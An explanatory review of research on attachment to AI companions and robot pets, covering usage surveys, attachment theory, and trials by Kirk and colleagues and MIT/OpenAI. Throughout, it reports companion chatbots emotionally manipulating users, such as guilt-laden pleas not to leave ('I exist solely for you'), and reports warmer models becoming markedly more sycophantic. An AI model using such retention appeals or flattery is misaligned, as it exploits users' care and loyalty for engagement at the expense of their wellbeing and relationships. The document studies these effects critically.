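# How attachment to AI companions and robot pets redirects people's care, time, money and loyalty

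## What AI companions and robot pets are, and what it means to redirect care

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person has an ongoing emotional relationship with, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. A robot pet is a physical machine that its owner looks after much as people look after a dog or a cat. People can become attached to either one, which means they seek closeness and comfort from that particular companion or robot and are distressed if they lose it. Attached people spend time and money on it and worry about it, and some stay with it when they have good reason to leave. It is less clear whether they give other people less as a result.

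Companion apps include Replika, which gives each user a customisable character; Character.AI, which offers a huge range of characters, many of them written by other users; and Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that began at Microsoft. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says such apps differ from ordinary AI assistants because they reply with empathy, have no particular task to finish and exist to support a long-term bond. He puts Xiaoice at over 660 million users, Character.AI at 28 million active users and Replika at 2.5 million. But *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites the Replika company's own figure of more than 40 million for 2025. The smaller figure presumably counts people who still use the app and the larger everyone who ever signed up, but neither measures how many users feel a bond.

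Many people form these relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention". *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five apps, covers only products that companies market as companions. The wider definition better fits how some of these relationships start. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman who began using AI in 2023 for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romance with a customised version of Claude, and she told Tait that it "just kind of happened".

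The best-documented user is probably Ayrin, a married nursing student in her twenties. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) profiled her under her online name. In the summer of 2024, Ayrin instructed ChatGPT to respond as her boyfriend, and it generated the name Leo. She used it for erotic chat, but also for exam revision, gym motivation and complaints about work. She was soon spending more than 20 hours a week on the app, and 56 hours in one week. Her husband was thousands of miles away, living with his parents to save money while she studied. Ayrin told Hill she was afraid of investing her emotional resources in ChatGPT instead of him.

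Robot pets require a different sort of involvement because they take up space in a home and can break. The best-known is Sony's Aibo, a robot dog with cameras and sensors. ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) describes it barking, cocking its head, waddling towards people and acting happy when someone pets it. Sony said in June 2026 that it would end sales in Japan once stocks ran out, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). By late November, the robots had sold out and production had stopped.

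Hiromi Inoue was among the owners who took their robots to a Tokyo children's festival for a blessing. She told an American broadcaster, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post carried, that she had first wanted a real dog. But a real dog needs walks and cannot come on holiday, whereas her Aibo goes with her on trips and to restaurants. So part of the appeal for her was that the robot needs less care than an animal. Other owners value being needed, and many of those interviewed for the study *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households through aibo* described the robot as something that "needs them" and responds to their care.

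### How many people use AI this way

The most useful figures for Britain come from a survey of 2,028 UK adults reported in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the survey before a trial in spring 2025. In the past year, 33% of respondents had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who reported any such use, 68% named a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT and 5% named one designed for companionship, though they could pick several products, according to a note in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

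The 33% includes people who asked a chatbot for comfort only once, which is not an ongoing relationship. The weekly and daily figures come closer to measuring companionship as defined above, though even a daily user may only want advice.

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the wording of the question. In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 UK adults whether they had ever interacted with a chatbot in the form of an AI companion, and 20.2% had (*Large Language Models in the UK*, 2026). On Kirk and colleagues' figures, only about 2% of adults had used a dedicated product for emotional purposes in the past year. Some of that gap may be growth between the two surveys, and "ever" covers a longer period. But the later question also counts people who tried a character app out of curiosity, and 31% of those who said yes had used one only once or twice. Another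 44% used one at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample.

Both surveys' figures are probably too high. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They matched their samples to the population on characteristics such as age and gender, but such samples can still be unusual in their use of technology. Among Enock and Margetts's respondents, 93% had used a chatbot built on a large language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Kirk and colleagues' respondents had also signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI. For the United States, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a national survey in which 16% of adults had used AI for social companionship. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional.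 This estimate can't be compared with the survey figures because it is a share of conversations, not people.

### Care, time, money and loyalty

People can redirect four kinds of resource towards a companion, and they do not always move together.

Time is the easiest to measure. Ayrin's hours came from her iPhone's screen-time reports, which are better evidence than memory, although an app can be open while its user does something else. Most surveys rely on memory. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 467 American and British adults who use AI socially reported an average of about 5.5 hours a week. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average, was 7.5 hours. Since nobody can report fewer than zero hours, a spread that wide means many people spend only an hour or two and a few spend far more. Studies that recruit only committed users miss the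 light users. *Digital Companionship* (2025), for instance, included only people who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika.

Records of subscriptions and in-app purchases show what people spend on AI companions. Researchers can also ask what people would pay, as Kirk and colleagues did in a preliminary study with a scale from £0 to £30 for a month's access. These hypothetical answers can differ from what people actually pay. When a co-worker asked Ayrin what she would pay for a version of Leo, her AI companion, that never forgot anything, she said $1,000 a month. She actually paid $200 a month for a plan that promised unlimited access, while she and her husband were trying to save money.

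Care is effort or worry on the companion's behalf, and it is harder to measure. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had come to feel responsible for the chatbot's existence and wanted to know how it would go on if the user could no longer talk to it. De Freitas argues that researchers should measure care separately from comfort-seeking, with questions about guilt and feelings of responsibility. A person who opens an app because she thinks the chatbot might be lonely is showing care rather than seeking comfort. Behaviour is also evidence, and an owner who pays for a robot's repair gives stronger evidence of care than one who ticks a box on a questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues gave participants the option of saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, which took a little time. Choosing to do so indicates attachment more than care, and politeness could explain some of the goodbyes.

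Loyalty means staying with a particular companion, or taking its side, when something else would be cheaper, easier or better. It becomes visible only when staying is hard, for example when a company changes a product and users must decide whether to leave, complain or try to get the old version back. Ayrin faced a small test of this kind every week or so, because ChatGPT could hold only about 30,000 words of a conversation. After that, a new Leo started with gaps in its memory. She grieved each time, then coaxed the next version back into character. By January 2025 she was on version 20.

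Her later history shows that care, time, money and loyalty can shift at different times. Software updates that month made Leo too flattering for her taste, and she drifted away, according to the Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, but she did not cancel the $200 subscription until June.

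### Replacing or adding

Displacement is researchers' term for time, care or money that goes to a companion and would otherwise have gone to other people or activities. Strictly speaking, an hour with a chatbot always displaces something, but friends and family care about whether it displaces time with them.

Dana, an invented person, has 30 free hours a week and spends five of them with a companion. Here is how her week might look without the companion, and three ways it might look with it.

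| Hours per week | No companion | Replaces friends | Replaces television | Leads to more contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 8 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Television | 14 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Companion | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Everything else | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Dana could be in the last column if she rehearses a difficult conversation with the chatbot and then rings her sister, or if she makes friends with other people who use the app. Her screen-time report shows five hours in all three cases. Even a detailed record of her time with the companion would not show which column she is in.

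A diary from before and after Dana downloaded the app may not show what the companion replaced. Suppose her closest friend moved abroad that same month. Her hours with friends drop from eight to three, and the diary matches the "replaces friends" column exactly. But without the app, those hours would still have dropped to three and she would have watched 19 hours of television, so the five hours she spends with the companion came from television. Comparing Dana with a neighbour who has no companion may also mislead, because people who are already short of company may be the most likely to download one. Separating the cases would require comparing Dana's week with the week she would have had without the companion, which nobody can observe.

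Real cases are just as hard to interpret. Hiromi Inoue's Aibo seems to have replaced a dog, not a person. Ayrin had moved many time zones away from her husband before she first opened ChatGPT, so some of the hours she spent with Leo might not have gone to anyone else. She also started an online forum for people with AI partners, spent more and more time with the people she met there, fell in love with one of them and asked her husband for a divorce. One could say that the chatbot ended her marriage, or that it led her to a group of friends and a new partner. Both readings fit the facts, because they differ only about what she would have done without it.

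Like time, money spent on a subscription is not available for anything else. Care may work differently. A parent who has a second child does not obviously love the first one half as much, and someone who fusses over a robot dog may have just as much patience left for a grandchild. De Freitas suggests that people shift care from humans to an AI that appears to need it, but offers this as a prediction for researchers to test.

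The answer also depends on what the companion is compared with. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with a world without the AI companion and with one where the companion is more responsibly designed. An app that eases someone's loneliness but nags her whenever she goes out to see friends might leave her better off than she would be without it, but worse off than she would be with a more responsibly designed app.

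### How researchers make the comparison

Researchers cannot observe Dana's other week, but they can sometimes find people whose weeks approximate it. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides what each participant gets. Some people in each group will have friends who move abroad and some will already be lonely, but with enough participants these differences balance out between the groups. A later difference between the groups then comes from what the lottery assigned, apart from a margin of chance that researchers can calculate.

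Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the same AI model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and nearly 2,000 of them talked to it on weekdays for four weeks. Because everyone talked to an AI, the trial shows the effect of warmth but not the effect of talking to an AI compared with not talking to one. The team also ran a second study whose participants had a single session and then none for a month, but it did not randomly assign people between the two studies. De Freitas similarly objects that the two studies he considers the strongest on whether companions replace human company had no comparison group without AI.

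A panel survey asks the same people the same questions at least twice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, twice asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, and used a language model to sort the answers into categories such as companionship and entertainment. Repeating the questions lets researchers see whether a change in companion use comes before or after a change in social life, which they can't learn from a one-off survey. But something else, such as a breakup or a new job, could still have caused both changes.

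In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control roughly takes the place of random assignment. For example, a company removes a feature or a service fails, and researchers compare users before and after. When Character.AI went down on 10 June 2025, AISI found that posts on a Reddit forum about the service rose to more than 30 times the normal hourly number. The timing makes any cause other than the outage unlikely. But the people who posted were probably the most upset, and researchers can't tell from a count of posts whether anyone spent the evening with a friend instead.

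Studies score loneliness or wellbeing on different questionnaires, so researchers often convert the results into standardised effects, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 places the average person above 69% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.1 places them above 54%. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who spent the month discussing emotional topics with the AI ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.11. That puts the average member of the emotional group at about the 48th percentile of the politics group. Nobody would notice a difference that small in a friend, although a few people could have fared much worse than the average.

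## Why people give care to machines: the theories

Most explanations of why people bond with machines start from attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain infants' ties to their caregivers. Bowlby argued that a child keeps track of whether a protective adult is within reach. The child seeks that adult out when afraid, in pain, tired or separated from them, and the urge fades once the child feels safe. Later researchers applied the theory to adult relationships, and some now apply it to chatbots.

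Attachment has four usual markers. An attached person seeks closeness to a particular figure, feels separation distress when that figure is gone, turns to them for comfort (a safe haven), and gets from their support the confidence to do things alone (a secure base). A toddler at a playground can show all four in ten minutes. She keeps her father in sight, cries if he disappears, runs to him when she falls over, and feels confident enough with him nearby to go and play on the slide.

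De Freitas argues that users of AI companions also show all four. As evidence of closeness, he cites his team's survey, in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. As evidence of separation distress, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only the loss of a pet scored higher. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) reports that nearly every participant with an emotional bond to an AI was distressed at the idea of losing it or its memories. People often misjudge how they will feel, so these answers are weaker evidence than users' reactions to real losses. As for the safe haven, talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness in experiments, although in one study daily texting with a randomly assigned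 person relieved it more.

De Freitas calls the secure base the most tentative marker. He cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used companions to practise social interaction. But practising does not necessarily improve social skills, and De Freitas points out that such studies rarely compare the chatbot with other kinds of support.

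In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) use the psychologist Mary Ainsworth's distinction between attachments and the broader class of affectional bonds. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important bond with one irreplaceable partner, whom the person wants to stay near and is distressed to be separated from. It is an attachment only if the person also gets security from the partner, as a safe haven and a secure base. On a strict reading of the theory, somebody who talks to a chatbot every day, loves it and would grieve for it may therefore have an affectional bond with it without being attached to it.

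Khan and Blagrove also doubt the usual measurements. They cite a review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, all of which used subjective measures and 16 of which lasted less than a day. Affectionate language is weak evidence of attachment, since people give names and genders even to robot vacuum cleaners. Better evidence of a bond would be that a person prefers her own companion to an equivalent one, and that her body copes better with stress when that particular companion is present. Khan and Blagrove don't rule out attachment to machines, and they note that other researchers have found that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment, even though God has no body.

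A bond may be enough to direct people's care toward a machine even if the machine doesn't make them feel safe. Khan and Blagrove report that some bomb-disposal operators turn down an identical replacement for a damaged robot and want their own repaired, which shows loyalty to that particular robot. Much of the research on AI companions uses "attachment" for this weaker bond.

### How an app could capture care

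The four markers describe what a person gets from a relationship. People also have a caregiving system, a motivation to protect and comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A small child seeks care and a parent gives it, while adult friends and partners swap roles. De Freitas argues that an AI companion can fill both roles for the same user, sometimes comforting her and sometimes appearing to need comfort.

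He overstates this by calling it unique to AI companions. His own comparison table lists pets and people as eliciting care too. Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, also elicited care, and Knox and colleagues recall that children were distressed when theirs died of neglect. The newer features are that a companion's messages can put the need into words and that its maker can profit from the time a user spends responding.

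De Freitas's account begins with a companion that appears to need something. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and the man immediately asked what was wrong.

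The user then comes to feel responsible for the companion. The woman with the insecure companion told interviewers that the companion might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while talking to her. She also suspected that the platform was nudging her to chat. Knowing that the companion is software does not always remove this feeling. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes an account in which a user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it was not real. Users in *Digital Companionship* similarly felt obliged to safeguard their companions' "memories".

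A user who leaves now gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need her. A new friend could replace the comfort, but would do nothing for the companion she feels she is deserting.

The last step De Freitas proposes is that care shifts from other people to the companion. The interviews and accounts above show only that some people feel responsible for a chatbot. How common this is, and whether anyone else gets less care as a result, are open questions. Feeling responsible can also push a user away. In the post that Knox and colleagues quote, the Replika user who worried about how the chatbot would go on alone had not talked to it since first having that thought about a day earlier.

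### What the theory predicts, and who has tested it

The usual explanation for displacement is satiation, the idea that people who get enough company from a machine look for less of it elsewhere. Suppose Dana turns down a friend's dinner invitation after an hour with her AI companion. Satiation would mean that she no longer feels lonely. If De Freitas is right, she may still feel lonely but not want to leave the companion on its own.

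The two explanations also predict different effects of design. If satiation causes displacement, a pleasant companion that never asks for anything should displace the most human company, and a needy one that leaves Dana drained should send her back to her friends. If caregiving causes it, the needy companion should displace more. Removing guilt appeals from an app would then protect users' friendships, but if satiation is the cause, removing them might only make the app a better substitute for friends.

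De Freitas predicts that a companion's pleas will work better on people who are more attached to it. An experimenter could test this by strengthening attachment through personalisation, repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure, then checking whether a plea to stay has more effect. De Freitas also predicts that guilt and feelings of responsibility will account for the link between using a companion and withdrawing from people, even after researchers allow for how much comfort users seek from it.

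Nobody appears to have tested either prediction properly. The closest experiment to the prediction about pleas is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). In it, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five messages meant to keep them from leaving. One of these was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" People who received that plea stayed for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after the ordinary farewell, but it was the least effective of the five messages. A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say kept people for 98 seconds. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, and the plea seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would say next.

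This counts against the simple version of the theory, in which any display of need triggers care. It is weaker evidence about committed users, because the participants had only just met Jessie and the researchers doubted that guilt would arise so quickly. Among people who wrote back after the plea, 54% replied politely, but that could be good manners rather than caregiving. De Freitas and colleagues also varied how long people chatted before saying goodbye, but time spent is a poor measure of attachment. Khan and Blagrove note that even infants do not reliably bond most with the person who does most of their routine care.

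Kirk and colleagues have in effect run half of the missing experiment. In their month-long trial, relationship-seeking versions of the AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about six percentage points compared with relationship-avoiding versions. So researchers can deliberately strengthen a companion's appeal. The other half would add a plea to the final session of randomly chosen participants and test whether it works better on those who had the relationship-seeking AI.

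The prediction about guilt is harder to test. A survey could measure guilt, comfort and time with friends, but someone who already sees less of her friends may feel responsible for the companion because it is what she has left. A trial would be more convincing than a survey if it gave each person one of two equally warm companions, only one of which expressed needs, and tracked how much time they spent with friends over several months.

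### Two older warnings

The worry about misplaced care is older than today's chatbots. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Bryson (2010) argued that people should regard robots, including digital assistants that listen and talk, as servants they own. She explained that by "slaves" she meant servants, not people whom someone owns. Her reason was that human time and attention are precious and nobody should waste them on something "of no consequence".

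Bryson would assess over-identification with a machine by asking how much time and money a person gives it, what else the person gives up, and whether the benefits outweigh the losses to everyone affected. This test is more demanding than asking whether users feel better. If a user spends five fewer hours with her friends, their loss counts too, even if she is happier than ever.

Bryson thought displacement was already happening. She argued that people have limited time and attention for social relationships and were spending more of it on "faux-social" activities such as radio, television and computer games. She proposed this as the likely reason for the decline in community life that the political scientist Robert Putnam had documented. Her explanation is a version of the satiation argument, and she gave no data to distinguish it from others. She also conceded that isolated older people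 are healthier with companions such as dogs, and that becoming too attached to a robot could sometimes benefit both its owner and society.

Bryson's remedy is largely about design. She would let people name and pet their robots, but she wanted builders to make robots to which owners could have no obligations. Their memories would be stored elsewhere and their bodies mass-produced, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a robot or a person from a fire. Knox and colleagues' empathic shutdown problem, in which attached people refuse to switch off a dangerous AI, is a more recent version of that fear. Ayrin's Leo, whose memory had gaps after every new version, was far from Bryson's ideal, and a companion that pleads with its user to stay is further still. Following her rule would stop caregiving capture at its first step, and one can accept the rule without sharing her view of television.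 In a later CITP post, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she allowed that emotional engagement with humanlike machines may be inevitable, and hoped that people would at least decide consciously how to divide their time and attention between machines and humans.

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, the roboticist Scheutz (2011) was more concerned with power than with wasted time. Human emotional responses evolved among creatures that could return them. A robot that feels nothing cannot return a person's attachment, and it lacks the empathy and guilt that normally keep one friend from exploiting another. Scheutz imagined a hacker taking over a household robot and using its owner's trust to sell her things. Audits of farewell messages suggest that such exploitation does not require a hacker, because companion apps already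 make emotional appeals to users who try to leave.

Scheutz's remedy is almost the opposite of Bryson's. He suggested requiring complex robots to process emotion in a way that could give them feelings about themselves and others. If that worked, a robot might decline to exploit its owner. But the owner might then owe the robot something, which Bryson wanted builders to avoid. A robot that only displayed guilt could make matters worse, because its owner might try to soothe that too.

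In an early statement of the argument, he raised the possibility that social robots could destroy human societies, but he later took a milder line. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which he co-authored, lists companionship and wellbeing among the possible benefits. It recommends rethinking relationships with robots to keep those benefits while reducing the risks of deception and subconscious influence.

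### Can caring for a machine be good in itself?

In *Are friends electric?*, Prescott and Robillard (2020) reply to Bryson and other critics. They argue that dolls and cuddly toys evoke feelings without causing much ethical worry, and that theatre audiences suspend disbelief without anyone accusing the actors of fraud. A person can see a robot as both a social partner and a machine at the same time. They suggest that the human capacity for concern about things that cannot return it is "perhaps something to celebrate rather than to criticize". Many valued human relationships, such as caring for someone vulnerable, are also unequal.

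This reply is only partly convincing. Looking after a frail parent is good partly because it helps the parent. If a robot feels nothing, caring for it benefits only the carer, for example by providing a routine or the sense of being needed that many Aibo owners value. Those benefits can be real. But admiring people's capacity for concern does not mean approving of everyone who makes use of it, just as admiring generosity does not excuse a bogus charity. Prescott and Robillard themselves see more ethical risk in relationships that are emotionally intense or in which the robot has more power.

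Prescott and Robillard also address the fear that people will exhaust their "emotional capital" on machines and have less for one another. They cite evidence that robots can help people learn social skills, strengthen their self-worth and form relationships with other people. In one study, robots prompted conversations between residents of an older people's community and drew them into its shared spaces. That setting is very different from one person alone with a phone at night. Prescott and Robillard make a stronger argument when they ask critics to explain how owning a robot would lead to losing human contact. They cite Bryson herself, who concluded in a separate paper that robot nannies were no more dangerous than existing childcare practices.

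### Is care a fixed stock?

Bryson's argument depends only on time and attention being limited, which is plainly true of time. De Freitas's depends on a stronger premise, that caring for a companion leaves less care for people. Care might instead be like an appetite that people satisfy where they can, or like a skill that improves with use. Prescott and Robillard lean towards the skill view for children and suggest that robot pets can encourage caregiving.

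The appetite view complicates De Freitas's own list of vulnerable groups. He expects older people who have lost relatives or pets to be especially susceptible because they have fewer outlets for care. But a widow with nobody left to look after could become dependent on a robot without displacing any care for people. Displacement is a greater concern for a parent of young children, or for the teenager who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school.

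The hours people can spend on care are limited, but it is unproven that the feeling also comes from a fixed stock, and research on human bonds gives some reason to doubt it. Khan and Blagrove object to ranking relationships on a single scale of strength, because providing security, regulating emotion and preferring a particular partner depend on separate mechanisms. Adolescents, for example, distinguish the people they turn to for security from those they simply spend time with. A girl might dote on a robot dog and still run to her mother when she is frightened.

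### What pets add to the argument

Pets are the closest precedent for attachment to machines. In studies that Khan and Blagrove cite, people often sought closeness to their pets as strongly as to their fathers or siblings. Pets also served as safe havens and secure bases, and reduced stress in children and adults. Strong bonds with dependent non-humans are therefore ordinary, and many people have them alongside marriages, children and friends. This weakens any general claim that care for a non-human must come at people's expense. However, the studies don't show whether pets take anything away from other people, because they measured owners' bonds with their pets and not how much time owners spent with friends.

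A dog also differs from a companion app in that its needs are real and can be satisfied. Once it has eaten and had its walk, it goes to sleep. A chatbot can express need at any hour, and a company that earns money from engagement decides how often it does. A chatbot can also comment on its user's family, which a dog cannot do. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants fell out with her parents over a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious it was to her, and promised to stay by her side.

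Robot pets fall between live pets and chatbots. Sony controls Aibo's behavior in a way that no breeder controls a dog's, and an Aibo can look as though it wants attention. But it cannot argue for that attention in words or tell its owner that other people don't understand her. The comparison with pets is therefore more reassuring about a robot dog than about a chatbot that asks its user not to leave.

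## Randomised trials: what happens to people assigned to talk with a companion

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people become more attached to a warm AI than to a cold one in two studies of 3,534 British adults. In one study, 2,028 people signed up for a month of weekday conversations lasting five to ten minutes each. In the other, 1,506 signed up for a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned how warm the AI was, whether the person discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations.

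The researchers made the AI warmer or colder by altering its activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. They took an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, on nearly 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then multiplied this vector, *v*, by a chosen strength, λ, and added it to the activations at one layer, *h*, to give *h* + λ*v*. Setting λ to 1 adds the full vector and makes the model warmer, 0.5 adds half of it, and −1 subtracts it, which makes the model formal and distant. The trial used five settings from −1 to 1.

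A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override it, and a participant who made a cold AI warmer would have undone the random assignment. The researchers tested this by simulating users who asked a cold model to act like a close friend, or a warm one to act like a tool. Models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

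The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with whatever they think. Across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest to 89% at the warmest. Some of the results below may therefore be an effect of sycophancy.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person may reach for a phone game every evening long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each week, they asked people how much they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that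 my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19, so more than half of the narrowing came from people coming to like the cold versions more. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

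Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones, and averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it looks more like a reaction to the ending than a craving that built up week by week. Sadness at an ending is also only a rough proxy for wanting, since people can be sad to finish a good novel without needing another one.

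Participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and this decline was also steeper with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues think the rising distress is worrying because of this decline. In a healthy friendship, excitement also fades, but people come to feel better understood.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship in future all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, which is already close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

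After learning that the servers would shut down, 44% of participants accepted an offer to say goodbye to the AI, though they got no extra pay for it. Those who said goodbye scored 66 out of 100 on separation distress, against 36 for those who did not, which suggests that they were not just being polite. The odds of saying goodbye were also twice as high after a month as after a single session. Doubling the odds less than doubles the rate, so if 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% would do so after one session, when they had met the AI only half an hour earlier.

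Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions of the AI than to cold ones, because many people with the coldest version said goodbye too. About 16% of those people felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of people with the other versions.

### How many extra people looked dependent

Averages can hide people who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress. Both lines rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more while their distress fell. The remaining 23% came to like it less while their distress rose, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

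The 23% depends only on whether each trend line slopes up or down, however gently, so it does not mean that 23% of participants were dependent on an AI. If the four patterns were equally likely, each would include 25% of people. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because any noise in the trend lines should affect all the groups.

The researchers express that comparison as a "number needed to harm", which is how many people must have the riskier version for one extra person to show the pattern. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the groups. For warm versions compared with cold ones it was 23, or about 43 extra people in every 1,000. The reported odds imply a rise from roughly 210 per 1,000 with a cold AI to 250 with a warm one. The number needed to harm was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones.

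Discussing feelings with a warm AI is closest to how people use companions. Roughly 270 per 1,000 people who did this had the harmful outcome, compared with roughly 180 per 1,000 who discussed policy with a cold AI. The difference is about 91 extra people per 1,000, a number needed to harm of 11.

These figures compare one kind of AI conversation with another. They do not mean that one in eleven companion users becomes dependent, because the month-long study had no group without an AI. Some of the difference may also reflect where the ratings started. The warm versions began with high ratings that had further to fall, while people tended to like the cold versions more over time, so liking was always more likely to decline in the warm group. The figure of 11 has stronger statistical support than the figure of 23 for warmth, which rests on a one-sided test that only just met the usual standard.

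### Health, mood and beliefs about consciousness

Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank with repetition. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health (measured mainly by questions about wellbeing, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness combined with questions about family and friends). For people chatting a few minutes a day, the margins of error rule out an effect of warmth on social health much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

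People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, which could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the policy ones did good. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with people who had only one session. Those who discussed emotions for a month were no better or worse off than the single-session group, while those who discussed policy were somewhat better off. The size of that gain is unclear because the published estimate, 0.09 standard deviations, is oddly close to the bottom of its interval, 0.08 to 0.25. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

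However, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, which weakens every comparison between them, including the comparison of goodbyes. Both groups came from the same pool, but someone willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from someone who signs up for one session. The link between separation distress and the wish for more AI companionship is also only a correlation, though a strong one. The comparisons of warm with cold, emotional with political, and memory with no memory were randomised.

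The trial also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month, people with warm versions rated how conscious AI assistants seem 11 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people with cold versions did. They also scored 5 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions, is self-aware, and feels pain or pleasure. Most people still thought AI was not conscious. But someone who half-believes that a companion can be hurt has a reason to look after it, so warmth could lead people to care for a companion even if it never asks them to.

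The difference in belief did not appear among people who had only one session, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure is needed to produce it. But the single-session group answered these questions a month after their conversation, while the others answered on the last day of their sessions. A single session might shift beliefs for a week before the effect wears off.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

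In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined social life more directly. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The team measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

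Over the four weeks, participants on average became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have happened anyway. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes.

The researchers also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than lighter users who had started with similar scores. Headlines about heavy use making people lonely tend to draw on this finding. But the researchers did not assign heavy use, so something else, such as a friend moving away, could have made people both lonelier and keener to chat.

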